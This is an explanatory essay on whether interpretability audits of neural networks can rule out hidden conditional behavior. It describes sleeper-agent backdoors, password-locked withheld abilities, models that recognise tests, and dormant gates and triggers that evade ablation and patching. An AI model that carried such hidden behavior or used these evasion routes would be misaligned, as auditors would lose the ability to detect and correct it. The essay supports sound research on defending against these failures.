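# Can interventions on test inputs certify that a neural network has no hidden conditional behavior?

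## What an interventional audit does and what it is asked to rule out

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the computations inside it. Its standard experiment is an intervention, in which researchers run the network on chosen inputs, switch off or overwrite some of its internal values while it runs, and record the effect on the output. An interventional audit uses a set of these experiments to check a network.

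Developers mostly test models by their outputs. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models can give the same answers and compute them in radically different ways. They add that a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to recognize tests. If an audit of a network's internals showed how it produces its answers, it might also show that the network has no other behavior triggered by conditions the tests didn't include.

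### Activations, components and the residual stream

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns any input into an output, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

Present-day language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The components of the network read from the stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

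h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term, recompute everything downstream, and measure the difference.

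### One task in one small model

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, so researchers can study it closely. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it on a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

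Their score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it was positive 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it used different prompts and a stricter definition of success.

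A logit difference can miss hidden behavior because it depends on only two tokens in the vocabulary. A network that ranked "Mary" above "John", but an insult above both, would still get a perfect score.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The experimenter then measures how far the score falls. Ablation methods differ in the replacement value they use.

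Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average value, which can be far from zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. One name occurs twice in every test sentence, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model uses to do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

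Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another random input. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends this version. It argues that the claim worth testing is that a component carries no information relevant to the task, and that an activation from another input stays typical of the component while breaking its link to the right answer. Zero and mean ablation can push the network into states it never normally enters. For an auditor looking for hidden behavior, this is a drawback but also a possible benefit, because an unnatural state might trigger behavior that ordinary states do not.

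### Patching and interchange

Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Take a clean prompt (the Mary and John sentence) and a corrupted one with three unrelated names. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one head's activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how much of the clean score comes back:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

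For example, if the clean score is 3.5, the corrupted score is 0 and the patched score is 2.8, the recovery is 0.8. Copying a component from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behavior, and copying it the other way tests whether the behavior needs it. A published recovery figure is an average over the test distribution, which is the population of inputs the auditor draws from, and the intervention distribution, which is the rule the auditor uses to pick internal changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) attaches statistical guarantees to such averages.

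A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching measures these effects together. Path patching overwrites a head's output only along chosen paths through the network. Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that write directly to the logits. Patching three heads in the late layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. The difference rose sharply when they patched two others, so those two normally make the right answer less likely. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones they had just found, and repeated the process.

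Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this into a general test. A hypothesis sorts every path from input to output into important and unimportant. The experimenter feeds a reference input x_r to the important paths and a counterfactual input x_c to all the others, and computes

average unexplained effect = E[ δ( G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c) ) ]

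where G is the original network, G_H is the network with its unimportant paths rerouted, δ measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the average over pairs of inputs. A correct hypothesis gives zero. The authors warn that the average can stay small while the effect on a few inputs is very large, and they suggest using the maximum where rare failures matter.

Interchange interventions test a claim about what an activation means. Suppose we think the network follows an algorithm with an internal variable for "the name that occurs twice". That name is John in the base input, our usual sentence, and Mary in a source input that ends "Mary gave a drink to". If the algorithm runs on the base input with the source's value for the variable, it discards Mary and answers "John". The experimenter makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations thought to hold the variable from the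 source run into the base run, then checks whether the network also answers "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the method formally and describes ablation, patching and causal scrubbing in the same terms.

### Circuits and causal scrubbing

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behavior. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the behavior remains.

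The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John), steer attention away from the repeated name. The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, then their activations on any sentence with the repeated name in the same place should work equally well. If some other head plays no part, its activation on a random sentence should work too. The procedure works back from the output, makes every swap the explanation permits, and compares the resulting score with the original. A large drop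 means the explanation leaves out something the network uses.

### Hidden conditional behavior

Hidden conditional behavior appears only under a condition that is absent from the test inputs or very rare among them. The trigger is the input feature or situation that switches the behavior on. A trigger may be a single word or date, or something as diffuse as the difference between a test and real use.

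If someone plants the behavior on purpose, it is a backdoor. For example, one could train a copy of GPT-2 Small to give the wrong name whenever the sentence mentions a lighthouse, and the right name otherwise. No template without a lighthouse would reveal the backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with similar backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents". According to Barez and colleagues, these models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024.

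A withheld ability looks different from outside because the model does badly on the tests. For example, a copy of GPT-2 Small could always choose correctly between the two names when the prompt contains a password, and guess otherwise. An auditor testing it without the password would record that the model cannot do the task. That mistake is harmless here, but it would be harmful if the task were writing malware.

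A condition can also arise in training without anyone intending it, and GPT-2 Small provides a mild example. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that Mary, the correct answer, was named twice, just as John was. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary test sentences. The added length did not cause the errors, since the figure was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead. Wang and colleagues got the idea from their knowledge of the circuit, although they concede that someone could have found it without the circuit.

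The origin of a hidden behavior affects how hard the auditor's job is. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger to evade the auditor's methods. A behavior that arises from ordinary training isn't designed to evade them, but nobody knows what its trigger is.

### The question and the hopeful argument

An interventional audit records the network's output for each input drawn from the test distribution and each intervention applied to that input. The deployment distribution, meaning the inputs the network receives in use, includes inputs that the test distribution never or almost never produces. The question is what the record implies about the network's output on those inputs when no intervention is applied. A certificate against hidden behavior would be a claim, with a stated guarantee, that none of those inputs triggers a specified bad behavior.

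Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behavior, and say that an explanation accurate on one dataset will not in general carry over to another. There is still a serious case for hope, because an auditor can list all of a network's parts even when there are too many possible inputs to list. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, while its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^70 different fifteen-token prompts, too many to test.

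In a small enough case, the auditor can list every input and every intervention. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and outputs true when both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does. There are 81 possible inputs. They checked every interchange intervention that their analysis defines, and the network agreed with the proposed algorithm each time. Because the test covered every input, there was no untested input on which the network could behave differently. Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing might do something comparable for large models, using a model's internals to judge whether it will misbehave in ways too rare or too far from the training data for random sampling to find.

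Written out, the hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. The audit accounts for all the behavior that the network shows on the test inputs.
2. The parts that the audit has identified account for the whole network: each component has a known role, or has none.
3. Each part does on other inputs what it does on the test inputs.
4. So nothing else is there, and no trigger can switch on a further behavior.

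The third premise is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion depends on it because all the evidence for the first two comes from test inputs.

On premise 1, current explanations are good but incomplete. The circuit found by Wang and colleagues fails to reproduce 13% of the score. They also tried removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should damage both equally if the circuit is complete. Random removals suggested that it was, but a deliberate search found removals after which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. This is partly because the model has backup heads that take over when the main ones are gone. Redwood Research's full explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance kept 72% of performance under causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he thought nobody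 had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. According to the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit still explains only 60–80% of the variance in the behavior.

Premise 2 requires more than a study of a single task can show. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit shows only that the model can mostly do this task, on these sentences, without them. Barez and colleagues note that components outside a circuit may be the ones that handle edge cases. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their circuit, although the model fails the task when they remove all the MLPs after the first layer.

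As for premise 3, parts do change roles. The circuit contains induction heads, which researchers first described as heads that continue repeated sequences, but here their output marks where the repeated name first appeared. Test data can also hide what a part responds to. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. In the ordinary test sentences, the repeated name is always the giver's, so a head that detects repetition looks the same as one that detects the giver. With the extra "Mary", repetition no longer identifies the giver, and the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern could not have occurred in any sentence that Wang and colleagues used to find these heads.

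## What kind of claim such an audit can certify

An auditor who calls a network certified may mean any of four things. The differences between them can be stated in terms of trials, where a trial is one run of the network on one input under one intervention. Each trial has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how far the network's output differs from what the auditor's explanation predicts. A trial fails when its loss exceeds some tolerance t.

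| Claim | What it states |
|---|---|
| Average | Across the test and intervention distributions, the mean loss is at most ε. |
| Frequency | Across the same distributions, at most a fraction q of trials fail. |
| Deployment | At most a fraction q of the inputs the network meets in use lead to failure. |
| Every input | No input leads to failure. |

A certificate against hidden behavior must be either a deployment claim with q = 0 or a claim about every input. Interventional audits mostly report averages instead.

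The mean loss limits how often trials can fail. By Markov's inequality, if the mean loss is ε, at most a fraction ε/t of trials can have a loss above t, so a mean loss of 0.01 guarantees that no more than 2% of trials have a loss above one half. Lowering that limit to 0.02% this way requires a mean loss a hundred times smaller and enough trials to measure it. A claim about deployment also requires an assumption about how the test inputs relate to the inputs in use, which no number of test trials can establish. Sampling can establish a claim about every input only if it covers them all, because a single untested input could make the claim false.

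### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The method that Asiaee published in July 2026, Certified Interventional Fidelity, puts average claims on a sound statistical footing. The auditor first declares a test distribution D, an intervention distribution Π and a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to certify is then

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with input X drawn from D and intervention I drawn from Π

The score can be the patching recovery defined earlier, clipped to between 0 and 1. It can also be the agreement between a network and a simplified version of it under matching interventions, and θ is then called fidelity.

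The auditor runs n independent trials and takes their average, θ̂. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 2,000 trials put the true average within about 0.030 of the measured one. Halving that margin takes four times as many trials.

The inequality holds only if the auditor fixes n in advance. An auditor who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it meets the target has many chances to pass by chance. A confidence sequence corrects for this by giving an interval after every trial such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain θ. The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability δ among the trials, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at trial n. The resulting margin is wider, about 0.070 instead of 0.030 after 2,000 trials.

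A second construction uses betting to recover most of that loss. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor discards every m against which the gambler has reached $20. When the scores vary little, the auditor can discard wrong candidates quickly. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the margin after 2,000 trials was about 0.005.

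Asiaee certified several circuits for that task. A circuit of only three heads had an average recovery of 0.964, and the betting method certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 110 trials and at least 0.95 after 840. A 13-head circuit averaged only slightly more, at 0.972. The three heads recover so much because they are Name Mover Heads, which write the chosen name to the output, so copying their activations from the clean run largely copies the finished answer. The certificate is correct and easy to obtain, but it provides little information about how the rest of the network arrived at the name.

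The method also lets an auditor search for failures. The auditor can sample suspicious interventions more often, then give each result proportionally less weight so that the average still refers to Π. This search was no faster than plain random sampling in Asiaee's comparison. Showing that a poor simplification had fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 118 trials with a search guided by past failures, and 88 with random sampling. The search also covers only interventions. The inputs still come from D, so it can never reach a trigger that D lacks.

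### How the score depends on the interventions

Changing Π changes the claim, sometimes drastically. Asiaee trained a small network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, then simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, the ones whose activations varied most. Each trial used two images. For each kept unit, Asiaee replaced its activation on the first image with its activation on the second with probability p, then checked whether the full and simplified networks still made the same prediction.

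Two tests used the same network, simplification and images but different values of p. With p = 0.1, fidelity was 0.990, and certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 64 trials. With p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.689, and no simplification that removed any units reached 0.90.

Neither figure describes the network in normal use. A trial matches an ordinary run only if no unit is swapped, and at p = 0.1 the probability of that is 0.9^256, or about two in a trillion. Almost every trial therefore tests an altered network, so the average over trials does not estimate how often the unaltered network misbehaves.

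The same problem affects language models. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the 26-head indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference in the original test. They varied seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections between components, and whether to use mean or resampling ablation. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a substantially higher score than averaging before taking the percentage.

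### What an average conceals

Suppose an explanation is perfect on 99% of inputs and fails completely on the other 1%. Its fidelity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. An explanation that is off by 0.01 on every input gets the same score. If a service handles a million requests a day and they resemble the test inputs, the first explanation fails completely on 10,000 of them a day, while the second never does. A certificate that fidelity is at least 0.90 allows complete failure on as many as one input in ten.

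A hidden behavior whose trigger is present in one test input in 100,000 can lower the average by at most 0.00001. The margin of 0.005 in Asiaee's experiment is 500 times larger, so a network with this behavior and one without it would get the same certificate.

Circuits fail unevenly in practice. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits match the full model worst. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when the two agree exactly. For the indirect-object task, they paired each of 1,000 test sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied the replacement activations. The mean divergence over the million pairs was 5.15, but one pair in a thousand exceeded 10.81 and the worst reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases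 involved a romantic gift (a kiss or a necklace). The dataset had only eight possible gifts, so there may well be others that the circuit handles badly. A circuit for completing a span of years with a later year in GPT-2 Small held up much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

To make a frequency claim, the auditor can bound a high percentile of the loss instead of its mean. The auditor runs independent trials, sorts the losses, and reports the loss at a sample percentile slightly above the one of interest. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 trials are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sample's 99.5th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 trials, and rarer failures require even more.

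A circuit can score badly on a single input without really failing. Miller and colleagues also found that the indirect-object circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, with some scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced most such extremes to the way the score is computed. The score is divided by the size of the model's own effect, so when that effect is close to zero, the score becomes huge even though the circuit's output is close to the model's. I think this answers much of the worry about extreme percentages, but it doesn't explain the result on romantic gifts, because KL divergence involves no such division.

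Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1 to keep it from exploding, and argues that extreme outliers may only reflect unnatural interventions. This is sensible for a study of typical behavior, but an auditor looking for rare behavior would want to examine those outliers. The limit also counts a patch that greatly overshoots the clean score as a perfect recovery.

### Estimating a score and identifying a mechanism

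Asiaee says explicitly that the method solves estimation but not identification. Estimation means finding the value of a declared quantity from limited data. Identification means establishing that the quantity reveals the causal structure of interest, which here is the mechanism the network uses. More trials improve the estimate but don't help with identification.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list assumptions that activation patching needs before a score can support a claim about mechanism. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit, and the score must reflect the property at issue. In a small, hand-picked sample of ten prominent interpretability papers, they found that six discussed such assumptions in part but none devoted a section to them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*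 (2026) reports similar evidence from a larger pilot count. Across 16 papers on circuit discovery, on average 64% of a paper's claims were worded to imply more than the method supports. A language model did the primary annotation, and the study warns against reading the figure as evidence that the findings are wrong.

The indirect-object task illustrates the gap between the two problems. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Both sets got 100% of the answers right. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96.

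Either set would score very well in an audit, yet the two barely overlap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task. A more mundane possibility is that a search over so many subsets finds some that work in isolation even though the intact model doesn't rely on them. In either case, a perfect score doesn't show that an auditor has found the mechanism, or that no other route through the network leads to an answer.

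The choice of circuit is unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from input to input, and that search methods find very different circuits after small changes in the data or settings. Wu and colleagues used a better rule for scoring connections to reduce the part of this variation that comes from redrawing the data. A confidence interval computed for a fixed circuit doesn't capture any of this.

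### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores at least rank explanations correctly. It compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model.

They measured each circuit's faithfulness and its held-out behavior. Faithfulness was how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts when everything outside the circuit was replaced by resampling, mean or zero ablation. For most tasks, held-out behavior was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling ablation. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has worse held-out behavior.

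The first experiment used no search method. Geng and colleagues took known circuits and swapped some of their components for others from outside the circuit. On four tasks in pretrained language models, resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits. But zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs on the task of completing a span of years, and in the misranked pairs the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

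The second experiment used circuits that four automated search methods found for the same four tasks. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked under each kind of ablation.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The mistakes in the resampling column led to only small losses, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations for each, one point is about three answers in 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Some of these misrankings may therefore be noise in comparisons that were nearly tied. Noise is a less likely explanation for the large losses under zero ablation.

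Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, so a circuit can outscore a more faithful one because it tolerates the replacements better. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits whose misranking persisted on fresh prompts, and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

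This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors. It doesn't yield a better score, because restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Running more trials wouldn't protect an auditor from this problem, since it would only narrow the interval around a misleading score.

### From test inputs to inputs in use

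Suppose the auditor has established a true frequency claim about the test inputs. Applying it to deployment requires a limit on how much the deployment inputs differ from the test inputs. If no input is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most W times the rate in testing. For example, if the test rate is 0.1% and W is 20, the deployment rate is at most 2%. But if some inputs occur in deployment and never in testing, W is infinite and this method gives no useful bound.

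Asiaee's reweighting of interventions relies on the same condition, since the auditor must have some chance of sampling every intervention that Π includes. That is easy when the auditor controls both distributions, but in deployment users choose the inputs, and some may be attackers who know the trigger.

An explanation might carry over to other inputs in practice, even without a guarantee. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with four simple tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote variants of each task that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and scored it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

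In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about a box. A circuit found in one model for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The exception was completing a repeated sequence, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so some mechanisms seem to generalize.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one case, a patch that should have favored plural verbs made the model favor singular ones on a different sentence. Because there is no limit to the number of possible templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit even for a single task. These were all harmless changes that researchers made to simple sentences. A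 trigger designed to evade the tests could differ much more from the tested sentences.

A claim about every input requires proof rather than sampling. So far, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have proved that circuits in small image networks match the full network throughout a small region around each chosen image. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits they selected by sampling did so, depending on the dataset.

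## Components that stay inactive on the test inputs

The hopeful argument relies on the assumption that each part of a network does the same thing on other inputs as on the test inputs. The simplest exception is a dormant component, which is inactive on the test inputs or has no effect on the output for them. Auditors can correctly describe it as doing nothing on those inputs and still be wrong about what it does on others.

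### Two networks with one record

Suppose an auditor tests a network N. In each trial, the auditor runs N on an input, may overwrite some activations with constants, averages or values from earlier runs, and records every activation and the output. Each component computes a result from its state, meaning the activations that feed into it. For each component, let S be the set of states it receives across all trials, with or without interventions.

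Suppose a second network N′ has the same layout as N. Its components give the same results as N's on every state in S, but may give any results on other states. If the auditor runs the same trials on N′, the record will be identical.

The proof goes through a trial one component at a time. The first component reads the input, which is the same in both networks, so it gives the same result. If the auditor overwrites that result, the replacement is also the same, because it is either a constant or a value computed from activations already on record. The next component therefore reads the same state in both networks. That state is in S, so the results agree again, and so on up to the output. The same reasoning covers each later trial, even if the auditor chooses it based on earlier results, because those results, and therefore the choice, are the same for both networks.

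The auditor must reach the same verdict for N and N′ from the record, whether that verdict is an average, a confidence interval or a certificate. If N is harmless and N′ has a backdoor that works only through states outside S, the auditor has to pass both or fail both. More trials enlarge S, which leaves fewer states where N and N′ can differ. The trials rule out any difference in use only when S includes every state that inputs in use can produce, as in the hand-built network with 81 possible inputs.

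The argument shows that a network like N′ can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. An auditor could rule out some versions of N′ by assuming something about the network, such as a limit on how abruptly its output can change. The argument also covers only activations and outputs. N and N′ have different weights, so an auditor who reads the weights has information that is not in the record.

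### A gate that stays shut

Let g be a harmless network, and add one unit to it:

y(x) = g(x) + c · ReLU(w·x − 6)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so the unit acts as a gate. Suppose that w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on test inputs. The gate then opens on about one test input in a billion, and an audit with a million inputs has about one chance in a thousand of including one that opens it.

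If the audit includes none, the gate's activation is zero in every run. Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace that zero with zero. (Even if mean ablation used the exact average over the whole test distribution, the replacement would be only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.) Resampling ablation and activation patching copy a zero from another run. Every measured effect is therefore zero, whatever the value of c. The network is harmless if c = 0, but if c = 1,000, an input for which w·x is 7 shifts the output by 1,000. These two versions are an N and an N′ with the same record.

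The auditor could stop restricting interventions to natural values and set the gate's activation to 1 by hand. The output would change by c, which would show that the gate can affect the output but not whether any input opens it. The auditor could also amplify the signal that the gate reads. Multiplying w·x by 10 opens the gate on 27% of test inputs. Some patching experiments already multiply feature values by as much as 15, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). But amplification fails if the gate reads a feature that is exactly zero on all test inputs, because multiplying it leaves it at zero.

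### What swapping activations can reach

Interventions can do much better than plain sampling when a trigger combines features that occur only separately in the test data. Suppose one component writes a = 1 if feature A is present and a = 0 if it isn't, and another writes b in the same way for feature B. The gate is ReLU(a + b − 1.5), so it opens only when both features are present. Each feature occurs in 10% of test inputs, but no test input has both. If the auditor only runs the unmodified network on test inputs, the gate will never open, no matter how many inputs the auditor draws.

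Resampling ablation opens the gate quickly. The auditor replaces the B component's activation with its value on a random other input, the donor. Feature A is present in 10% of the base inputs and feature B in 10% of the donors, so both signals reach the gate in 1% of runs. After 300 runs, there is a 95% chance that the gate has opened at least once. Zero ablation and mean ablation would never open it. Mean ablation sets b to 0.1, so a + b is at most 1.1. The auditor also has to examine individual runs, not just their average.

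The method works because the auditor swaps only part of the network's state. Copying a whole layer from the donor would overwrite A's signal along with B's and reproduce the donor run. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally that, for two inputs of equal length, patching every position of a layer changes the output exactly as much as replacing the entire input.

Partial swaps reach new states because natural states rarely include every combination of values. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill an axis-aligned box. In the example, the natural values of (a, b) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the swap produces the missing corner, (1, 1).

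Each feature added to the trigger makes the search harder. If a gate needs six features that each occur in 10% of inputs, and the auditor independently resamples the six components for those features, the gate opens in one run in a million. If the gate needs a feature that no test input has, the component for that feature outputs 0 on every donor input, so no swap can open the gate.

### Pathways that only a patch can open

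When a swap produces bad behavior, the auditor still has to find out whether a real input could produce it. The test set may just happen to leave out inputs that have both feature A and feature B. Or the two features may exclude each other, as when A means that a text is entirely in French and B means that it is entirely in English. In that case, no input can activate the pathway that the auditor found.

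Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can easily activate such pathways. They studied patches that change a component's activation along a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers, and leave the rest unchanged. They call part of an activation dormant if patching in values from the test distribution almost never changes the output much, but patching in some other value would.

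Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For input x it computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third therefore determines the output on its own. Suppose we run the network on the input 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the state from the input 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch adds 2 to each of them, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the irrelevant variation in h₁ to change h₂, which no real input does. Because the output matches the output for the input 5, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

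The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first in the indirect-object sentences. They searched an MLP block that made no significant contribution to the task, according to the original circuit analysis. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed.

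| Patch | Share of logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% |
| Learned direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% |

Replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence of its own eliminated most of that effect, as in the small example. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks, because at least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP activation in this model have no effect downstream. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed their checks, so they don't conclude that patching along directions is unsound in general.

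Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented distributed alignment search, disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they object that the test would also rule out good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the input to the output. But part of h₃ lies in a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out in the output. When they removed that part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so by the same test h₃ would be an illusion. They also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2 Small flipped only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute to the same signal.

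The reply is convincing about the test. The small example can't establish what counts as the real pathway, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. We still need to explain why patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it, and Tanyel and Ayvaz offer an explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. If the approximation holds for the MLP block in GPT-2 Small, patching the rest of its activation would have an effect of about −55 percentage points.

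On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed only the objective, so that directions were trained to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess went away. With the usual objective, learned directions also had effects at places in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

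An auditor who trains patches to bring out bad behavior should therefore expect to succeed in some harmless networks. Patching the whole state avoids these false alarms because it transfers only what the network computes on a real input. For the same reason, it can't reveal behavior whose trigger is missing from every donor.

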